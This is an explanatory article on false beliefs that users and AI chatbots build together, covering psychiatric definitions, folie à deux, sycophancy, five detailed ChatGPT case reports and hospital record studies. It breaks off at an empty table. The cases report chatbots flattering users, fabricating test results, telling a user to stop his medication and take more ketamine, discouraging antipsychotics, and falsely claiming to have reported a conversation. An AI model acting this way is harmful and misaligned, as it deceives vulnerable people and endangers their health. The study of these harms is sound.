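# False beliefs built jointly by a user and an AI assistant over many sessions: how they arise, how to detect them and how to respond

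## What a jointly built false belief is

A jointly built false belief is one that a person and an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, have both helped form or strengthen over repeated exchanges. Typically, the user first mentions a hunch, for example that the spacing of prime numbers hides a code. The assistant calls the hunch promising, names it and suggests how to develop it. The next day the user returns, treating the name and the additions as settled, and the assistant builds on them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes the clinical version of this cycle, in which a user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user's conviction rises and the next round starts from that stronger conviction.

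To build a false belief jointly, the user and the assistant must each take up what the other has added. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date and believes the wrong answer has only picked up misinformation. The initial error can come from either side. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) separates cases where the system introduces a mistake into a person's thinking from cases where it affirms and elaborates a mistake the person already held. Osler calls the outcome of both a "distributed delusion", and uses "delusion" for clinical illness and, more loosely, for any belief that departs from reality.

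That looseness is a problem because an amateur with a worthless theory and a patient with a psychotic illness need different things from the people around them. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) define "AI-associated delusions" more narrowly, as persistent false beliefs that a person and an AI system actively construct through sustained interaction. *Playing with the dials of belief* adds that milder shifts in conviction are more common than outright delusions, though nobody has yet done population studies to measure how common either is.

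### Delusions, overvalued ideas and mistakes

A delusion is a symptom of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, delirium, dementia and other conditions, and a doctor cannot tell from a delusion alone which of them a patient has. Psychosis is a broader term, meaning a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing what is not there) and disorganised thought.

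The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusion in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009, revised 2022) compares. The glossary defines it as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person firmly holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. It excludes beliefs ordinarily accepted in the person's own culture, such as articles of faith. The chapter on schizophrenia defines delusions only as fixed beliefs that a person keeps even when the evidence goes against them. This second definition rightly doesn't require falsehood, because a delusion can happen to be true. If a man is convinced on absurd grounds that his wife is unfaithful, psychiatrists would call his belief a delusion even if she is having an affair. A great many false beliefs are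 also not delusions.

Delusions also differ from one another in ways that have little to do with their content. The usual dimensions, according to *Dimensions of Hallucinations and Delusions in Affective and Nonaffective Illnesses*, are these:

- conviction: how sure the person is;
- preoccupation: how much of the person's thinking the belief takes up;
- distress: how much suffering it causes;
- disruption: how far it changes what the person does.

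Conviction can vary separately from preoccupation, distress and disruption. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* reports an analysis of 74 people using a standard rating scale for delusions. Affect (mood and emotion) predicted preoccupation, distress and disruption, but not conviction. Conviction was associated only with a measure of how people update their beliefs, and that association fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A user may therefore sound more certain every week without becoming more distressed, or may have stopped sleeping while still voicing doubts.

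Overvalued ideas, which are unreasonable beliefs that the person still doubts at least a little, lie between delusions and ordinary mistakes. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009) show in *Understanding delusions* that this boundary is hard to draw. They cite Karl Jaspers, the German psychiatrist and philosopher, who listed three marks of delusion (extraordinary conviction, imperviousness to argument, impossible content) and then dismissed them as merely external. Two politicians from opposing parties can each see all three in the other, though neither is deluded. Jaspers cared about where the belief came from. A "delusion-like" idea grows understandably out of a person's moods, experiences or other symptoms, whereas a primary delusion arrives as a direct experience of meaning that nobody can trace to anything else.

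On that scheme, a belief built over weeks of conversation looks more like an overvalued or delusion-like idea than a primary delusion, because an outsider could use the transcript to trace how it developed. This complicates diagnosis. Kiran and Chaudhury report Walker's earlier complaint that clinicians tend to decide first whether a patient is psychotic and then call the belief delusional or overvalued to match.

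An ordinary mistake is easier to tell apart from a delusion, at least afterwards, because the person gives it up after reality testing, which means checking the belief against evidence or people independent of it. The amateur shows the prime-number theory to a mathematician, hears why it fails, feels foolish and drops it. Such a person may have been very sure, and may have lost money and sleep, but was never deluded. Even here, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against drawing the line too sharply, because delusion-like experiences are widespread among people with no psychiatric illness.

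### Folie à deux

In 1877 the French physicians Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), in which a delusion appears to pass from one person to another. *Folie a Deux* lists their three conditions for it: a more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one; the two live closely together, cut off from outside influence; and the delusion is somewhat plausible, drawing on experiences, hopes and fears they share. Later psychiatrists called the first person the primary and the second the secondary. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* describes the classic account, in which the primary was ill, the secondary had been mentally sound, and the secondary's delusion faded soon after the two separated.

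Diagnostic manuals have listed the idea under different names. It is "induced delusional disorder" in the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and was "shared psychotic disorder" in the DSM-IV. The DSM-5 no longer lists it separately and, according to *A Longitudinal Case of Shared Delusional Infestation*, places it in a residual group of "other" psychotic disorders.

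The classic picture of folie à deux has not held up well. In *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006) compared 42 usable case reports from 1993 to 2005 with an earlier review of 61 cases. Isolation was common, in 64% of the newer cases and 84% of the older ones, and all but one of the newer pairs were relatives or couples. But 12 of the 42 secondaries had a further diagnosis such as schizophrenia or depression, and doctors relied on separation alone for only eight of them. Arnone and colleagues suspect that closeness to the primary often only determines when an already susceptible person falls ill. Published case reports lean towards the unusual, so these percentages may not match those in the wider population of cases.

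Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, apply the idea to chatbots, and part of it fits well. The conversation is close and private and can go on at any hour. An isolated user has fewer people who might object to the belief. The user and the chatbot also reinforce each other, because the user's beliefs go back into the conversation and shape the next reply.

The roles fit less well. In the French accounts a dominant believer wins over a passive one, whereas here the idea often comes from the user, and the assistant that confirms it may believe nothing. Dohnány and colleagues use a chatbot's "belief" to mean only its capacity to play the part of someone who has one. They also note that chatbots reverse themselves too readily when a user pushes back, and that a user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start again. This makes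 a chatbot more pliable than a spouse. Osler puts the assistant somewhere between a notebook and a companion. It can store what the user tells it, as a notebook does, and confirm it, as a spouse does when a couple remember a holiday, but it corrects the user much less than a spouse would.

So "shared" has a weaker meaning here than it had in 1877. The assistant asserts the false belief, elaborates it and carries it forward in text, which is enough for the user to encounter it again as if it came from another mind.

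### How an assistant carries a belief forward

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Before each reply, the model reads its context, which includes the conversation so far, instructions from the company running the service and, in some products, saved information about the user. It then writes a likely continuation, which becomes part of the context for the next reply. After a hundred exchanges about a secret code in the prime numbers, the context holds dozens of the assistant's own statements that the code is real, and a reply that treats the code as real fits that context better than one that doubts it. Augustin and colleagues describe this as role-play, in which the chatbot starts out as a polite, helpful assistant and a user can draw it into another role over many turns without meaning to.

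Training also pushes an assistant towards agreement. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people score sample replies, then tune the model to produce more of the kinds that score highly. Dohnány and colleagues point out that these people have the usual human preference for hearing that they are right. Their scores therefore reward both accuracy and validation, without separating the two. The result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant may still correct a wrong date. Sycophancy matters more over months than over minutes, because people may also prefer, and return to, chatbots that agree with them.

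A new session, meaning a new conversation from its opening message, starts without the belief on the assistant's side, because earlier talk does not ordinarily alter the model itself and those messages are no longer in the context. The user may bring the belief back by pasting in yesterday's summary or by using a coined term as though everyone knew it. The product may also bring it back through persistent memory, which consists of notes or retrieved passages from earlier sessions that the software puts into the context of a later one. A user who pastes in a summary knows it is there, but a memory note can affect the conversation without the user seeing it, and it can omit the doubts that surrounded the original. For example, the software might summarize the same conversation as "thinks he may have found a pattern in the primes" or "discovered a pattern in the primes", and the next session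 will go differently depending on which note it kept.

### Machines in delusions, before and after they answered

People have had delusions about technology for at least two centuries. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins with James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him through magnetically charged gases. An account of his belief was published in 1810. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described the "influencing machine", a mysterious apparatus that patients believed was causing their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. It resembled the most advanced technology of the day. In Slovenian hospital records, delusions of influence and control increased after radio and television arrived. At one American outpatient programme, 104 of 201 patients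 with delusions between 2016 and 2024 had delusions about technology.

These delusions formed without the machine doing anything. Bokhari and colleagues cite patients who had delusions about the internet without ever having used it, having absorbed the idea from the culture around them. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue for calm because people with psychosis have always included books, films and new inventions in their delusions.

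A radio, however, does not reply to what its listener believes about it. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous said he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because television is one-way. AI really does talk to the patient. Augustin and colleagues suggest, as a working hypothesis, that delusions *about* technology may be giving way to delusions built *with* it, and they leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one. An affirming reply in a transcript does not settle the matter. As *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes, contradicting a delusion often fails too, so the encouraging reply may have left the person no worse off than another reply would have.

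In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Augustin and colleagues' summary, he pointed to how real the exchanges feel and how poorly people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. He had no cases, but by his own account in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had tried the chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling". After users and relatives began writing to him, he became personally "quite certain" that the link was causal, but he called that opinion uninteresting and asked for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments.

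### The label "AI psychosis"

By mid-2025 newspapers were calling what those letters described "AI psychosis", though the term is not a diagnosis. In a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reprinted, Ashleigh Golden of Stanford's medical school said that the term was "not in any clinical diagnostic manual", but acknowledged that it described a worrying pattern of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use the term only as a descriptive label and do not propose a new syndrome.

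One objection to the word "psychosis" is that it overstates the condition. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American for *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that he and his colleagues examined 17 cases from media reports and found clear signs of delusional belief but no hallucinations or disordered thought. The word is wrong for the amateur mathematician, who may have no delusion either.

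Torous objects instead to the word "AI", as overstating the chatbot's part. He treats psychosis and expected a surge of such patients after reading the news, but did not see a surge. He thinks any case involving a chatbot now gets the label, whatever the chatbot did. He, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux have proposed sorting cases by four roles a chatbot can play. A catalyst sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, an amplifier worsens existing symptoms, an object is what the delusion is about, and a co-author encourages risky action through a story that develops over time.

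A chatbot's role can differ even when the behaviour is the same. Torous gives the Harvard Gazette the example of a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of that delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. Another person has a diagnosis and is managing it well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. In that case, the chatbot is an amplifier. Torous thinks true catalyst cases are very rare and hard to prove from press reports, which often leave out a family history of schizophrenia or weeks of lost sleep beforehand.

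## Individual cases described by clinicians and journalists

Journalists published the first detailed cases in the summer of 2025, and psychiatrists began publishing their own at the end of that year. Five cases are documented from the user's opening question onwards, all involving ChatGPT. Two of the users, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, gave their transcripts to reporters, and the other three became hospital patients.

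### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

On 6 May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. ChatGPT explained it correctly. The conversation moved to physics, and when Brooks remarked that current methods looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the turning point, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation. The replies were mostly straightforward before Brooks's remark and became flattering after it. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counts only 36 messages between the question about pi and ChatGPT's announcement that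 Brooks had "pierced the veil". OpenAI had withdrawn a notoriously flattering version of ChatGPT about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so that version can't fully explain the flattery.

Brooks himself contributed a loose idea that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics", suggested uses for it and wrote programs to test it. Brooks, who had not finished high school, ran the programs without understanding them. ChatGPT reported success even when real attempts to break encryption made little progress. The reporters consulted the mathematician Terence Tao, who found precise technical meanings of words blurred together with looser ones.

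The invented success led Brooks to believe that he could break the encryption protecting banks and ought to warn people. On 15 May he sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. One expert replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT said the others had not replied because the findings were so serious, and on 17 May it told him that a security agency was probably watching him. Brooks began looking through his curtains for a black van before he went out.

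Brooks had doubts from the first night, when he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded crazy or delusional and it answered "not even remotely crazy". Over the three weeks he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a "role playing loop" that existed only inside the conversation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces ChatGPT's reply that this could not be a fantasy because he had cracked 1024-bit keys. ChatGPT had fabricated that result. When his brother told him six days later that he seemed manic, ChatGPT replied that his brother had not seen the whole process, and cited Brooks's requests for peer review as one sign that he was not deluded.

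In Milton's account, Brooks twice consulted Google's Gemini, the chatbot usually credited with freeing him. The first time, he described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini replied that if it were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. He took this reply to ChatGPT, which agreed. By 24 May he believed that he had decoded a message from aliens, and dozens of junior researchers had ignored his emails about it. Their silence had already shaken him, as Michigan Public (2026) also reports, when he opened a fresh chat with Gemini and asked neutrally how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he relayed each chatbot's answers to the other, until he could no longer believe ChatGPT.

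The wording of the question and the lack of earlier messages probably mattered more than the choice of chatbot. When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude short excerpts from the original conversation to continue, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

The case ran from 6 to 24 May, which is 19 days, the number Milton gives, rather than the 21 usually reported. The usual figure of 300 hours would then come to nearly 16 hours a day, but Milton and the complaint both give more than ten, so the number of hours is best taken as approximate. The volume of text is clearer, with Brooks writing about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

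Clinicians still disagree about whether Brooks was deluded. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis because he had smoked it for decades. His therapist, who first saw him in July, thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Vasan was judging from text, and the therapist met him after he had stopped believing the theory. His repeated doubts and how quickly he gave up the theory fit an overvalued idea better than a fixed delusion.

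### Eugene Torres and the false universe

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, after a painful breakup, he started a conversation with it about the simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer-generated copy. ChatGPT asked whether reality had ever seemed to glitch. He answered that it hadn't really, but that he did feel something was wrong with the world. The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) reports that ChatGPT responded by telling Torres he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within.

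He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape by unplugging his mind from it. He asked ChatGPT how to do this and told it which drugs he was taking. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic) and interact with people as little as possible. He followed the advice. He also asked whether he would fly if he jumped from a 19-storey building fully believing that he could, and ChatGPT answered that he would not fall.

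All this took about a week, and Torres says he chatted for up to 16 hours a day. About five days in, he wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. ChatGPT attributed this to "the Pattern". In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) date the case more loosely, to "early 2025", and write that the belief formed "within weeks".

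Torres needed $20 to renew his ChatGPT subscription. He lost trust in ChatGPT when its suggestions for raising the money, which included pawning his smartwatch, did not work. "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," he wrote. ChatGPT replied that it had meant to break him, that it had done the same to 12 other people and that it was now reforming itself. Torres believed this too. By the time the article appeared, he had replaced his earlier false belief with another, that he was corresponding with a sentient AI whose morality he had to protect from OpenAI.

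Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks and Torres each came to suspect flattery but carried on. Brooks had even called ChatGPT a "hype man", and ChatGPT agreed. Accusing the assistant did not get either man out of the conversation, because a confession is another reply that fits what the user has just written. After Brooks's belief collapsed, ChatGPT told him repeatedly that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company who studied the transcript, that ChatGPT could not do this. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the claim was convincing enough to make Adler wonder whether he was mistaken. Brooks's lawyers treat ChatGPT's later apologies as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to him, but the apologies are poor evidence of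 that, for the same reason as its claim about 12 other victims.

The technology writer John Gruber objected to how the Times framed Torres's story. Gruber (2025) wrote that the article has plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions, but none that it caused them. He is right about causation, since Torres raised the simulation theory himself, was already taking ketamine and was in a fragile state. But the Breakers and the instructions about drugs came from ChatGPT, and a user and an assistant can build a belief together even if the assistant didn't start it.

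### Three hospital patients

The clinical reports include examinations, medical histories and follow-up, which newspaper accounts usually lack. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT, at first partly for mundane questions. Then she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

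ChatGPT at first warned the woman that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. During another sleepless night, she gave it details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more and told it to use "magical realism energy". It listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions resolved on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

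Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, a newer model she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after sleeping badly while travelling by air, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time the delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that the relapse supports a merely coincidental role for chatbots, but they conclude from the first set of chat logs that ChatGPT helped the original delusion form. These readings can both be right, because sleep loss and a stimulant, with no antipsychotic, may have been enough to bring on the second episode, while its subject carried over from the first.

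A Danish student in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs apart from modest amounts of alcohol, which makes his case harder to attribute to other causes. He had been using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that ChatGPT knew him. Over the next four weeks, he and ChatGPT developed a story in which he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe. In this story, his task was to predict the stock market to protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States had announced in April 2025. ChatGPT linked his ideas to events in the news and urged him to keep his ideas from people who would not understand.

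He wandered the grounds of the Danish parliament for two days, until the security service asked him to leave. He also wrote to several politicians. His family took him to hospital, where doctors detained him and sedated him by injection. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs. He left after five days, and later said he had still been psychotic but knew what to say. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Three weeks later he had no delusions, and after seven months he was well and working full time.

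Nobody treating him had looked closely at his use of the chatbot. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article on AI and delusions and contacted the journalist who wrote it. His psychiatrist read the full log only after that. The log showed how grandiose his thinking had been, and the final diagnosis became a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He is sure the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT, and his doctors agree, though they concede that they cannot know. He had also been under strain because both his parents were seriously ill, another close relative was dying and his thesis was due. Young adults who have never used a chatbot can also have a first manic episode.

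*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the third case, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had taken large amounts of psilocybin mushrooms at a party, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He asked ChatGPT how mushrooms could "unleash" his potential. Later he asked whether he had "completed life", and it replied that he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it reinterpreted this as a change in his perception. It advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also suggested how he might brand and promote his revelations.

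At the hospital, he asked ChatGPT what mania was, and it answered that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing a chatbot's advice. A belief he had built with ChatGPT was now interfering with his treatment, whatever had started it. After doctors detained him, he accepted olanzapine. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks and later recovered fully, even after he stopped olanzapine. Sleep, abstinence, medication and the ban coincided, so his recovery doesn't show what effect the ban had. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken before he fell ill are the likelier cause of the illness and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative.

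*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who used cannabis and anabolic steroids, had been psychotic on drugs before and was sleeping little because he was working ever longer hours with AI. He believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of this work, and that a symbol an AI tool had generated resembled one from his childhood. His delusion was plainly about AI, but Caldwell and Ho had no chat log, so nobody can tell whether AI also helped to build it.

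### What recurs, and who contributed what

Assistants told Ms A, Brooks, and the patient described by Shah and Morrin some version of "you're not crazy". Ms A was told this as she was growing more certain, but Brooks had asked outright whether he was, and Shah and Morrin's patient had asked whether his experiences were real. Dismissing those two users' doubts was probably the most damaging thing the assistants did, because a user who voices a doubt has a chance to ask someone else. Larger collections of chat logs would be needed to tell whether this pattern is typical.

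The users usually supplied the subject and the emotional stake, such as a dead brother, a wish for a bigger life or a feeling of being destined for something. The assistants supplied most of the detail, including names, missions, apparent test results and reasons why other people failed to understand. Ms A is a partial exception, since she pushed ChatGPT to continue despite its warnings.

All five spent long stretches in conversation, and Brooks, Ms A and the patient described by Shah and Morrin also lost sleep. Torres gave up his sleeping pills, but the Times does not report how he slept without them. The Danish student's family noticed him sleeping less on a trip early in the episode, but his smartwatch recorded around eight hours on most nights. Isolation varied more between cases than the newspaper stories suggest. Torres cut people off on ChatGPT's advice. The student had a girlfriend,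 friends and a close family, and his family got him to hospital. Brooks hid the extent of his belief from his brother but sent screenshots to four old friends, who were delighted, and one of them became caught up in the belief too. Friends and family protect a person only if at least one of them is able and willing to object. Withdrawal can also be part of the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already withdrawn and psychotic when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

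People had often come to trust the assistant because it was useful for everyday tasks. Brooks had used ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and Torres thought of it as a powerful search engine. Shah and Morrin's patient had relied on AI at home and at work for years. Pierre and colleagues suggest that "deification", treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence, may be a risk factor. Knowing how the technology works does not always protect against false beliefs, since Ms A had studied language models and understood them well.

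### How much a single case can prove

A chat transcript records the order of events, which people tend to misremember. Brooks's transcript, for instance, shows that he had the vague idea and ChatGPT gave it a name. When a transcript is accompanied by a medical history and a drug test, a case can also refute a general claim. Ms A's first episode refutes the claim that chatbots feature in delusions only passively, as a radio does.

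These users are not typical. Torres wrote to the Times because ChatGPT told him to, the paper found Brooks through a post on Reddit, and the student came forward after reading about people like himself. Someone who spends one evening on a worthless theory and drops it the next morning has no reason to contact a journalist or a doctor. So the cases cannot show how common such beliefs are or who is most at risk. Adding more cases does not necessarily help, because the same people can appear in several collections. Paech, Lin and Haber (2026), for example, studied chat logs from 19 users, many of them from a support group and some already covered by the media.

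For details missing from the transcripts, these reports rely on people's accounts, which memory and personal interest can affect. The report that Torres had no psychiatric history relies on his word and his mother's. Brooks now works full time for a support organisation for people with similar experiences and is suing OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joins his claim with several others. These interests don't make his account false, and much of it can be checked against the chat, but his lawyers chose which passages to quote. The evidence from the transcripts is also incomplete. The reporters read hundreds of the more than 3,000 pages of Brooks's chat and used AI systems to search and summarise it. Shah and Morrin had the transcript of only one long conversation and could not rule out that their patient had told ChatGPT how to behave in another.

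Drugs, mania and sleep loss are harder to rule out as causes, because each can produce grandiose ideas on its own. Mania also makes people talk more, sleep less and take up projects energetically, so long nights with a chatbot may be an early symptom of the episode they appear to cause. A reader cannot tell from a transcript whether the chatbot use was a symptom or a cause, because the transcript does not record how the person was sleeping or feeling in the weeks before it began.

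No one knows what would have happened to these five people without the chatbot. Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. A better reply was therefore possible, but he had already taken the drugs and gone days with almost no sleep, so he might have become just as ill even with that reply.

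## Hospital records and collected reports of harm

Hospital records let researchers compare the number of cases with the total number of patients treated, which single case reports cannot do. A support group has also collected accounts of harm, and OpenAI has published an estimate based on its own users.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched its records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched progress notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for AI-related words. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two raters then read the notes and discarded incidental matches. This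 left 73 of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care.

The raters put 28 of the 73 in an "AI psychosis" group, meaning that chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. The AI psychosis group is 0.013% of the 215,712 mental health patients, or about one in 7,700. That is fewer than one new case a month across the whole medical centre, so it is unsurprising that Torous saw no surge in his own clinic. The 215,712 include people treated for conditions other than psychosis, so the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher.

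The true number is probably higher too, because a case could enter the count only if a patient mentioned a chatbot or a clinician asked about one, and somebody wrote it down. People who never saw a psychiatrist could not be counted at all. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reports that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys of the public and of chatbot users in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but the Vanderbilt notes record chatbot use of any kind for only 45 patients with psychosis. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, one Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. If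 those seven are among the 28, one attentive clinician accounts for a quarter of the cases.

On the other hand, 28 may overcount the delusions that a chatbot helped to build. The raters had to infer from a clinician's notes that the chatbot had made the patient worse, and the hospital's clinicians already suspected a rise in such cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, calls AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The records show that clinicians meet patients who fit the description, but not how those patients would have fared without a chatbot.

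Bergson and colleagues also assigned the 28 cases to the four roles proposed by Flathers, Roux and Torous. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six (21%) and a catalyst in three (11%). One case fitted none. The raters had judged that chatbot use worsened the psychosis in all 28 cases, but a chatbot can be the object of a delusion without having helped to build it.

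The raters classed no chatbot as a co-author, the role in which a chatbot develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. This role is the closest to a partner in a jointly built belief. Its absence probably reflects what clinicians write down. A doctor might note that a patient discusses his mission with ChatGPT without recording which of them came up with the mission. Each case also received only one role, so if a chatbot both wrote part of a delusion and strengthened it, the raters may have classed the chatbot as an amplifier.

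Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they are starting to experience. If so, people may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, before the chatbot could have worsened their illness. Doctors may also ask more questions during a first episode than during later ones, and so learn more about chatbot use. Youth is less likely to explain the difference from the neutral users, because the two groups had similar median ages (27.5 and 29).

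### The Danish notes

Østergaard and two colleagues had already done a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services saw 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found matches for 126 patients. For 38 of these, two of the researchers agreed that chatbot use might have harmed the patient's mental health. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems.

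Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly concerned delusions, which is 0.02% of all the patients. That is close to the Vanderbilt rate, but the match only weakly supports either number, because both depend on what staff happened to write down. The Danish team also counted patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot. The same notes describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

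Mentions of chatbots in the notes rose over time. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He also calls the cases found "the tip of the iceberg". The search certainly missed unrecorded cases, but its results can't be used to estimate how many.

### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians coded each account, and a third clinician settled disagreements.

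The coders found delusions in 102 accounts (55%). They agreed only moderately on this, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Morrin and colleagues suggest that short accounts written after the event did not always show how firmly a person held the belief or whether they had checked it. Some of the 102 people may therefore have had overvalued ideas or made ordinary mistakes.

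In 50 of those 102 accounts, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The coders could count only what people chose to mention, so it may have done so in some of the other 52 as well. For the same reason, chatbots may have challenged beliefs in more than the three accounts, out of all 185, that mention it. Readers also can't determine from these accounts who first proposed an idea, as they often can from a transcript.

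The most common theme among the 102, found in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. Scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries appeared in 16. Among the 83 people whom the coders did not class as clearly delusional, only two accounts involved such discoveries. This collection, like the case reports, includes almost no amateurs who wasted a month on a worthless theory and then dropped it.

Users and relatives gave different accounts of what had happened:

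| Recorded in the account | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
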